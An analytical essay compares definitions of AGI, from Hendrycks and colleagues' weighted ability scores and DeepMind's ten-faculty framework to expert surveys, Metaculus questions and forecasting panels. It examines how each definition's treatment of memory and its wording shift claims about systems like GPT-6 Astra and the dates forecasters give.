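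But Reynolds's own example weights would make the problem slightly worse. They give reasoning 14%, speed 6% and storage 7%, so a system with zero for storage and full marks for everything else would get 93% instead of 90%. GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to about 64%. Reynolds says the weights are only illustrative and that others could defend different ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights could be reasonable. They defend equal weights by arguing that nobody knows which abilities matter most in AI systems. In people, scores on reasoning puzzles predict other abilities well, but this may not be true of machines. This uncertainty is a fair reason not to copy human weights, though equal weights are also a guess.

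Reynolds's second objection is that a single test cannot show whether a system's abilities last. In the paper's example, a model scores 70% on reasoning but only 30% when retested in a new session the next day. This is unlikely in a model with fixed weights, which would reason equally well on both days unless it had relied on something in the first session. The forgetful expert would therefore do very well if given the same exam again.

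Reynolds also proposes teaching the system something new and checking later whether it remembers it without outside help. This would detect the forgetful expert, though the storage tasks already do much the same. Another of Reynolds's measures tests whether a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses survives a change in conditions. It uses a correlation, so a system whose scores all fell by half would count as perfectly stable.

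It is also unclear whether human tests suit machines at all. A psychologist can infer a lot about a person from a short memory test because earlier studies have shown how the results relate to other abilities in people. No such studies support the same inference about a new kind of machine. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they use each test as a direct measure of one ability. Their reasoning puzzles, for example, count towards reasoning and not as evidence of general intelligence.

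This reply works better for tasks that resemble ordinary work, such as recalling a conversation, than for laboratory tests like sketching as many designs as possible in a minute. It also means that the total is a different kind of number from the *g* factor, which psychologists infer from the way abilities vary together across many people. Hendrycks and colleagues instead add up the abilities of one system. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to research on human intelligence, which has a definition of it.

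The human theory doesn't settle every detail either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the approach with taking its abilities from a theory that AI developers cannot rewrite to suit themselves. But someone still has to choose the weights, how to add up the scores and the conditions for testing memory, and these choices can decide the result. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that the theory also changes as research advances. That paper uses the theory to assess how general an AI system is, but keeps only five kinds of task from it.

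### What released assistants can remember

Many released systems now keep some information between sessions. ChatGPT, for example, can save facts about a user and draw on past chats, and could already do both when GPT-5 came out. Agents for long tasks such as programming often keep notes in files. When a session becomes too long for the context window, some harnesses replace the older part with a summary, as OpenAI's did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

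These are all forms of external memory. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a survey of research that such methods substantially improve what a system retains and retrieves, but that most of the memory is still outside the model. It also describes a test called Belief-R, in which many models had trouble revising their conclusions when they received new information. Saving a correction is therefore not enough, because the model also has to revise any conclusions that depended on the old fact.

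It is unclear whether the storage tasks allow a system to use saved facts or old chats. The rule against external tools gives internet search as its example and does not mention either. If a tester allowed them, a system with a good text memory could probably pass about half of the tasks.

| Storage task | Weight | Could saved text be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Following a user's preferences and corrections | 1% | Probably, if the harness loads them in every session |
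| Carrying out a procedure it was taught | 1% | Probably, from a written note |
| Recalling a story | 1% | Yes, if it can still find the full text |
| Recalling what a user discussed, and when | 1% | Probably, if the old chats have dates |
| Repeating a short text exactly | 1% | Yes, from the old chat |
| Recalling a set of words or pictures | 1% | For words; pictures need saved images |
| Matching names with faces, voices and other details | 2% | Only for written details |
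| Recalling a film | 1% | Only from a detailed summary |
| Redrawing a diagram | 1% | Only from a very exact description |

On this estimate, text memory would raise GPT-5's score by five or six points, to 62% or 63%. A system that also saved images and recordings might score higher. These figures assume that the system finds the right note every time.

The tasks also make the note fairly easy to find, because nearly all of them name what the system should recall or show it a cue. A request for yesterday's phone number, for example, already indicates what to search for. The exception is the task that requires the system to apply preferences and corrections without a reminder. If a user mentions a change in weight and asks for a body mass index a week later, the system has to use the new weight. Of the storage tasks, this is the closest to the lamp, and it is worth only 1%.

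Newer models should do better than GPT-5 on some of the other abilities, but in August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish their definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. A newer model with fixed weights cannot score above 90% if the tester rules out external memory, however good it is at everything else.

### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed another way to compare AI with people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses), problem solving and social cognition. It treats learning and memory as separate faculties. It also proposes measuring speed alongside the ten, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give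 speed a 10% weight.

The researchers would give private tasks to an AI system and to a large sample of adults who had finished secondary school. They would report the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. A system might be at the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 10th for memory, and the researchers would not average the two.

One proposed milestone is a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the real share would be higher, but still well below half. A machine could therefore miss the milestone and still perform as evenly across the faculties as most people do.

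Burnell and colleagues treat memory in almost the opposite way to *A Definition of AGI*. They care about what a system can do, not how it does it, and they would test the whole system with its built-in tools, so an assistant's built-in store of notes would count. The rule in *A Definition of AGI* could give the same assistant zero for storage.

Burnell and colleagues say a drawback of their approach is that the same model will seem more intelligent with a better harness. They compare this to saying that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. But they think it is becoming impractical to test the model alone, because developers often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. Their approach is better for a shop that wants to know whether an assistant can run its returns desk, but a researcher who wants to know what the model itself has learned needs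 the stricter rule.

No released system has yet been judged under the framework. The paper's profiles are hypothetical, and Burnell and colleagues say that there are no good tests yet for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to create the missing tests.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Greg Brockman called it the beginning of "the AGI era". He suggested that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang's claim followed on 6 September. Neither claim came with a definition of AGI.

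The AGI Society responded by comparing Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. It found no generally accepted test. Astra itself had no results for some of the proposed tests. For Turing's imitation game, which tests whether a machine can converse like a person, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

OpenAI reported uneven results for Astra. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an AI can use a computer. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These figures do not show how people would do on the same tasks, so they cannot establish whether Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's Charter.

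OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. But the AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. Even if a company's models can together do everything on a list, no single one of them is necessarily general.

The strongest evidence that Astra is AGI was its result on ARC-AGI-3. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* quotes ARC Prize as saying that Astra represents meaningful progress towards generalisation but that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". In the same article, the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh says the test measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation but leaves out much of human intelligence. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because AGI is supposed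 to be general.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of AI companies, went further, replying to Huang within hours that there were "no evidence and no definitions" behind the claim, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus has helped develop two standards himself. He co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, and in response to Huang he referred to a list of ten tasks that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher.

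| Who | Verdict on Astra | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman | Personally thinks it is AGI | None stated |
| Huang | AGI has arrived | None stated |
| ARC Prize | Progress, but no claim of AGI | Learning new skills efficiently |
| Walsh | ARC-AGI-3 cannot establish it | The full range of human intelligence |
| Marcus | No evidence of AGI | Ten tasks; also a well-educated adult |

Brockman and Huang's claim is easiest to defend if "general" is used in Blaise Agüera y Arcas's broad sense, but by that standard AGI arrived years before Astra. If AGI is defined by the ability to learn, Astra's mastery of unfamiliar games is evidence for the claim, though only for skills it can pick up in one session. If AGI must match a well-educated adult, the claim fails unless Astra can also remember what it learned a week earlier.

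### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Marcus and Brundage agreed on their list at the end of 2024, as part of a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They treat success on at least eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The tasks are:

1. Watch a new film, follow its plot and answer questions about the characters' motives.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
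3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
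8. Write screenplays good enough to win an Oscar, with little or no human help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
10. Turn any mathematical proof written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, arguing that several of these tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The complaint is partly right. Three of the tasks require prize-winning work, and a system that passes eight can skip only two, so it must do at least one thing that hardly any well-educated adult can do. But Marcus set this standard almost two years before Astra came out, so he did not invent it to exclude Astra.

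After the release, Marcus wrote in a post quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten, and that he would like to see whether Astra could make progress on them. His remark is weaker evidence than a test result because it doesn't show that anyone had tried Astra on all ten under agreed conditions.

Astra's results are relevant to at least two of the tasks. Its successor reportedly scored 100% in November on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which resemble the fourth task but are far simpler than most commercial video games. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof resembles the tenth task, but formalising one proof is much less than being able to formalise any proof.

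None of the ten tasks requires a system to remember what it learned from one day to the next. A fast enough machine might write even a prize-winning book in an afternoon, though a person would need years. A system with expert skills that forgets overnight what it learned that day could therefore win the bet for Brundage and still score zero for memory storage under the definition Marcus helped write.

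## Surveys and forecasting questions: how the wording moves the date

Anyone who surveys people about when AGI will arrive has to define it. In the main surveys and forecasting questions of recent years, forecasts of when AGI, or something close to it, will have a 50% chance of having arrived range from 2028 to 2116. Differences in definition cannot explain this whole range, because the forecasts also came from different people, in different years and in different answer formats.

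### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-controlled comparison. It reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, about 15% of those contacted. The survey used two definitions of machines that outperform people at everything.

- **Tasks question.** High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
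- **Occupations question.** An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when this is true of every occupation.

For both questions, respondents were told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

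Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, and 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations. Groups this large should hold similar beliefs about AI on average. Yet the tasks group gave a 50% chance by 2047, and the occupations group only by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037. All these figures are now dated, because the researchers answered only seven months after GPT-4's release.

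Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's pairs and averaged the curves. The dates 2047 and 2116 are the years in which the average probability reaches 50% for their respective questions. They are often called medians, but neither is the median respondent's answer. A minority with very late dates can move such an average a long way. If a fifth of respondents thought that machines would never do every job, the average would reach 50% only when the other four-fifths averaged 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgement.

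The gap of 69 years is also in the wrong direction. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks that make up any occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. The gap therefore mostly shows that researchers answer differently when a survey describes nearly the same event in other words, rather than how much longer they expect a harder kind of AGI to take.

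Grace and colleagues do not know why the occupations question produced later dates than the tasks question. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations question, people estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. People may also have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work, or have answered about adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instructions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that they imagined a few jobs, such as priest, staying human even when machines are better at every task, or that they did not think carefully.

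Their suggestions for the last occupation are weak evidence against the explanation about physical work. The largest category was computing and mathematics (91 suggestions), followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts. Apart from some in healthcare, few of these jobs depend mainly on physical skill.

Another possibility is that people picture a task as something short, like drafting a contract, and an occupation as years of work with the same customers. The expert that forgets overnight could do nearly everything on a list of short tasks and still be unable to keep a job. A survey could test this guess by giving everyone the same introduction and stating how long the tasks last.

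### The same gap in every edition

AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, has run it four times. In the 2016 edition, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the occupations date was already 122 years away. The Manifold prediction market question *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance* lists the occupations dates from later editions, up to 2023.

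| Edition | People in the survey | Every task, 50% | Every occupation, 50% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the newest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, though the researchers had answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from.

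Even specialists can confuse definitions from different surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the gap in the 2023 survey but wrongly gives the tasks definition as machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording requires much less than beating people at every task. It comes from a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013, which Müller and Bostrom (2025) describe in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The median date its respondents gave for a 50% chance of such machines was between 2040 and 2050.

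### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts and revise them later. Its two main AGI questions each replace a general description with a list of tests, and a single AI system has to pass every test on the list. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) has the easier list, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has the harder one.

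| Question | Test | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Pass for human in a typed conversation, at the standard of an old competition for chatbots | Skill |
| Weakly general AI | Score 90% at working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to | Skill |
| Weakly general AI | Reach the 75th percentile in the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams | Skill, with a limit on experience |
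| Weakly general AI | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Learning |
| General AI | Pass for human for two hours, with text, images and sound, while judges try to expose it | Skill |
| General AI | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions written for people | Physical ability |
| General AI | Average 90% on exam questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in each | Skill |
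| General AI | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Skill |

Both questions also require that one unified system be able to pass the tests and, for example, explain its answers. A company could not use a chatbot for the conversation and a separate robot for the car.

Only the easier question explicitly tests learning. The harder one also requires physical ability and more knowledge, but a system could pass it with skills its developers had already trained into it. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* objects that a rigid model might still count even if it couldn't create new capabilities for itself.

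Neither question requires lasting memory. A two-hour conversation fits into one session, and developers can train a model on the video game before the test, so that what it learns is already stored in its weights. The expert that forgets overnight could satisfy the harder question if it had a robot body and finished assembling the car the same day.

Both Metaculus questions ask when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", whereas AI Impacts asks when something will be feasible. A system able to pass the tests might therefore exist for some time before someone ran them and Metaculus could count it.

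In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for general AI (about 1,900). Both dates had moved later since the winter of 2024–25. For weakly general AI, the December 2024 forecast was December 2026, the July 2025 forecast was May 2027 (1,663 forecasters), and the early 2026 forecast was April 2028. The forecast date was about two years away in both December 2024 and July 2026.

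In February 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for general AI was April 2030. It had moved to July 2032 by August and was June 2033 at the end of October. A copy of the forecast saved in March 2026 gives a slightly earlier date, September 2032, and the median had hardly changed by July.

Forecast dates can move later without forecasters becoming more sceptical. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next four years, so her median is two years away. If the first year passes without AGI, only the remaining three years are possible, and her median moves half a year later even though she hasn't changed her mind about anything else. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* also warns that an aggregate can move entirely because different people are forecasting. The number of forecasters on the harder question rose by about 400 between February 2025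 and July 2026.

### A panel with a demanding definition

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, "superforecasters" with strong records on earlier questions, and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers from April and May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as human labour.

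This is harder than doing well on average, because a system that fails in one occupation does not qualify. By contrast, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey whose definition required machines to beat only the median person paid to do each task, on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks overall.

The panel's definition doesn't mention memory, though many professions depend on it. The expert that forgets overnight could pass or fail, depending on how one counts tasks. An accountant's work might consist of 95 kinds of task that take less than a day and five that take longer. The system could skip all five and still meet the 90% requirement in that occupation, even if those five took up half the accountant's year.

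The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date under the same assumption was 2047.

A conditional median leaves out the possibility that the event does not happen in the period. To include it, one multiplies the two probabilities:

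P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

The experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% around 2057, seven years after 2050, the date people are likely to quote.

These are rough figures, because medians across people do not strictly multiply. Three invented forecasters show why.

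| Forecaster | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Cleo | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Median | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.27 |

Multiplying the two medians gives 0.40, but the median forecaster's chance is 0.27. Multiplying medians gives the exact answer if every forecaster has the same rank on both questions, so that those who think AGI most likely also expect it soonest. The panel's published medians do not show how closely its members fit this pattern.

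The question also differs slightly from asking when AGI will arrive, because panelists had to predict when more than half of the panel would *agree* that it existed. They might agree late, because professionals take time to notice what a system can do, or early, because a product impressed them. According to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, the institute had to revise an earlier report after mishandling a similar question that asked people to predict what others would say.

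In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave its own estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by January 2043. It counted AGI as achieved once computer programs could do every human job for $25 an hour or less, even if different jobs needed different programs. The panel's answers imply about 27% by 2043, if the probability rises evenly between the published dates. A reader who saw only "20% by 2043" and "2050" might think the two forecasts disagreed much more than they do.

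### How the panel has done so far

The panel's AGI forecast will take decades to check, but some of its shorter forecasts are already informative. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they take human experts. When the spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the longest tasks that any model completed 80% of the time took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5.

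On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which doubled the record to 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than four-fifths of the increase that experts had expected by December had come in 18 days. The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Reaching eight hours would take less than one and a half more doublings.

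Experts may also have underestimated the speed of AI progress in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave an even chance that AI could solve long-standing problems of that kind by 2050. If mathematicians accept OpenAI's proposed solution, from September 2026, to the prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, the event came far earlier than either group's middle date.

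This record is only weak evidence that the panel's AGI date is too late, because AI has improved fastest in software and mathematics, while the panel's definition depends on the non-physical occupation where AI improves most slowly.

### The dates side by side

Another poll used a definition closer to everyday usage. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including kinds of work it was not originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The median answer is therefore three to five years. This is a small media poll, but it is newer than the other surveys.

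| What has to happen | Who answered | When | 50% date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 1,714 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 774 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2116 | None stated |
| Every task, as in 2023 | AI researchers, from a sample of 1,580 | December 2024 | 2042 | Same question as in 2023 |
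| Every occupation, as in 2023 | AI researchers, from a sample of 1,580 | December 2024 | 2098 | Same question as in 2023 |
| A program for any job at $25 an hour or less | Future Fund | 2022 | None given; 20% by January 2043 | None stated |
| One system passes four easier tests | About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | August 2028 | Someone tests and announces it |
| One system passes four harder tests, including a physical one | About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | October 2032 | Someone tests and announces it |
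| AI beats the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation | Panel experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 (80%); most panelists agree |
| The same | Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 (80%); most panelists agree |
| AI matches a well-trained person, including on new kinds of work | 103 researchers | October 2026 | In three to five years | None stated |

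Metaculus forecasters can put probability on dates beyond the end of the scale, and in August 2025 they gave only 1.4% to general AI arriving after 2199. Their median therefore includes the possibility that it never arrives. The panel's 2050 estimate, however, assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it does not.

### Separating the definition from everything else

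The answer format has a large effect even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and the other half how likely it was to be reached within fixed numbers of years, such as 10 or 20. For the tasks question, people who named years gave a 50% chance after 17 years, in 2040, while people who named probabilities reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057.

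Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight. The 17-year difference between the formats is almost as large as the change in the forecast date for tasks between 2016 and 2024. But it cannot explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because the researchers asked both questions in both formats.

Forecasts also depend on who answers. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than other researchers did. A sample can also skew towards people who are keen to reply. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey had attended a conference on AGI, and that this group was the most enthusiastic about completing it.

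In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and staff at Anthropic, which published the results, the same questions. Among the public, 39% expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff. The question was not about AGI, but the gap suggests that a survey with few people from the leading AI companies, like that of AI Impacts, will produce later dates than one with more of them.

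The effect of time is easiest to see when the same people answer again. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 of its experts and superforecasters how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. It asked them in 2025 and again in 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the AI Impacts survey, the respondents change between editions, and the 2023 edition drew on more venues than the 2022 one. But the 2023 respondents from the two original venues answered much like the whole sample, so the new venues probably do not explain the 13-year drop from 2022.

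The table lists the comparisons in which most other things stayed fixed.

| What differed | Comparison | Difference in the 50% date | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition and introduction | Every task or every occupation, 2023 | 69 years | Population, date, mix of answer formats |
| Answer format | Naming years or naming probabilities, 2023 | 17 years | Definition, population, date |
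| Year of the survey | Every task, 2022 or 2023 | 13 years | Definition, answer formats; similar population |
| Region of first degree | Asia or elsewhere, 2023 | 11 years | Definition, date |
| List of tests | Weakly general or general AI, July 2026 | 4 years | Website, date, answer format |
| Kind of forecaster | Experts or superforecasters, 2026 | 3 years | Definition, date, answer format |

Wording has the largest effect in the table, but the introduction and the order of the questions also changed in that comparison. The two Metaculus questions are a better example of how a harder list of tests affects the forecast date, although forecasters choose which question to answer, so the groups may differ. The four-year gap between the two forecasts is small compared with the uncertainty within the harder question. At the end of October 2025, the middle half of its probability ran from October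 2028 to June 2045.

People also disagree a great deal when they all answer the same question, and a precise definition removes neither this disagreement nor each person's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all the panel's forecasts, about half the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts.

Comparisons between surveys are much harder to interpret. The median Metaculus date for general AI is 18 years earlier than the experts' date for AGI, even though the Metaculus definition includes a physical test and the experts' definition does not. The experts' definition requires a system to beat strong professionals in every occupation, which is far more demanding than passing Metaculus's four tests. But the forecasters are also different people, and the experts' date is conditional. Nobody can say how much of the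 18-year gap comes from each difference.

None of these surveys changed what the definition says about memory while keeping the rest of it the same. The Forecasting Research Institute could do this by telling a random half of its panel that the system must also still be able to use next month what a colleague taught it today. If both halves gave the same date, that would suggest forecasters expect memory to arrive with the other abilities, or think the work already requires it.

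## Forecasts that turn on memory and generalisation

Some forecasters have explained how their dates for AGI depend on memory. They mostly agree that today's models learn badly on the job, but disagree about whether that has to change before AGI arrives and how long the change would take.

### Waiting for machines that learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, wrote in June 2025 that AGI was further away than many of his guests believed, because models do not improve with experience as employees do. He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of pupils, each of whom leaves after one mistake. The next pupil has only the teacher's notes on what went wrong.

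Patel gave an even chance that AI could do a small firm's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing missing invoices. He gave the same odds that AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032. He made both forecasts on the same day, so the four-year gap cannot reflect a difference between groups of people. But the gap only roughly measures how much time the learning requirement adds, since taxes are also a much narrower task than white-collar work in general.

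In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who once led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, told Patel that you cannot tell an AI agent something and expect it to remember. He thought fixing this and other weaknesses would take about a decade. He was talking about useful agents, though people often quote the decade as his date for AGI, a reading the episode's title supports. AGI could hardly come before useful agents, so his estimate is better read as a minimum for AGI.

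Other sceptics also point to problems with planning, reliability and learning from few examples. These are separate from continual learning. An assistant could, for example, keep everything it learned and still need a huge number of examples. DeepMind trained its program AlphaStar on 971,000 human games of *StarCraft II*, or about 18 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game. The program then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. If a clerk learns a task from ten demonstrations, an assistant that needs 100 times as many would require 1,000, which few managers would be willing to provide.

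However, copies of a machine can pool their experience. If a thousand shops used the same assistant, it might encounter a thousand broken lamps in a day, but this would not help it learn a rule that applies in only one shop.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

The most pessimistic of the detailed forecasts was *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in Open Philanthropy's essay contest. To estimate the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded.

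| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
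| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe economic depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The step about learning concerns training time, not memory. If researchers found the right algorithms in 2038, they would have only about four years to train the system to do nearly every human job. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, learned quickly because a computer can simulate the board and work out who has won. A self-driving car has to learn partly on real roads, where experience comes slowly and mistakes can cause harm. One of the essay's authors found it hard to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by practising on thousands of children at once.

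A critic replied in the comments that even human-like learning would be fast enough. People learn most physical skills within ten years and can do research after about 20 years of experience. A machine that ran ten times as fast would therefore need two years to become a researcher, even if its copies shared nothing.

Resolving this dispute would hardly change the overall estimate. It would rise from 0.4% to 1% if the learning step were certain, or to 2.5% if the cost step were certain instead. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are pessimistic mainly because their forecast requires so many steps to succeed together.

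### Multiplying many estimates

Another commenter objected that some steps tend to succeed together, such as cheaper computing and larger chip production, so the chance of getting both is higher than the product of their separate chances. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that the steps are linked but had already allowed for this. Their 46% estimate for chips and power assumes that AGI algorithms exist and are cheap to run, and they would have given a much lower figure otherwise.

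This answers the point about correlation well, but other problems remain. Success in one area can make up for failure in another. Suppose that five independent quantities each have an even chance of being above average. The chance that all five are above average is 1/32, about 3%, but the chance that their *sum* is above average can still be 50%. The critic who thought human-like learning was fast enough used this example to argue that a very efficient algorithm could make up for poor hardware, but later acknowledged that the essay does consider such algorithms. Robots are a clearer case, since an AI that could do all office work but no physical work would not satisfy the list, yet it would change the economy enormously.

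The last five steps imply a 62% chance that something derails progress, which seems too high given the timing of the first five. If the first five have only about a 1% chance of being complete by 2043, then in the rare cases where they are, they will probably have finished shortly before the deadline, leaving little time for a war or a pandemic to intervene.

Long lists of steps also tend to produce low overall probabilities because people are reluctant to call any single step nearly certain. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%. A low result is still correct if every step is necessary and the estimates are good, but it is very sensitive to which steps are listed.

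The critic's and the essay's numbers differed more than their views on the role of learning. The critic thought that AI learns much more slowly than people and would probably transform the world long before it caught up. The author who replied agreed, and expected the first AGIs to be "expensive and uneven".

### Can notes replace changes to the weights?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that longer context windows might be enough for continual learning. If so, AGI would not require a new kind of memory. Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that longer context windows cannot be enough, because people spend years building new concepts on top of old ones as well as keeping track of information. In his view, no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a world expert.

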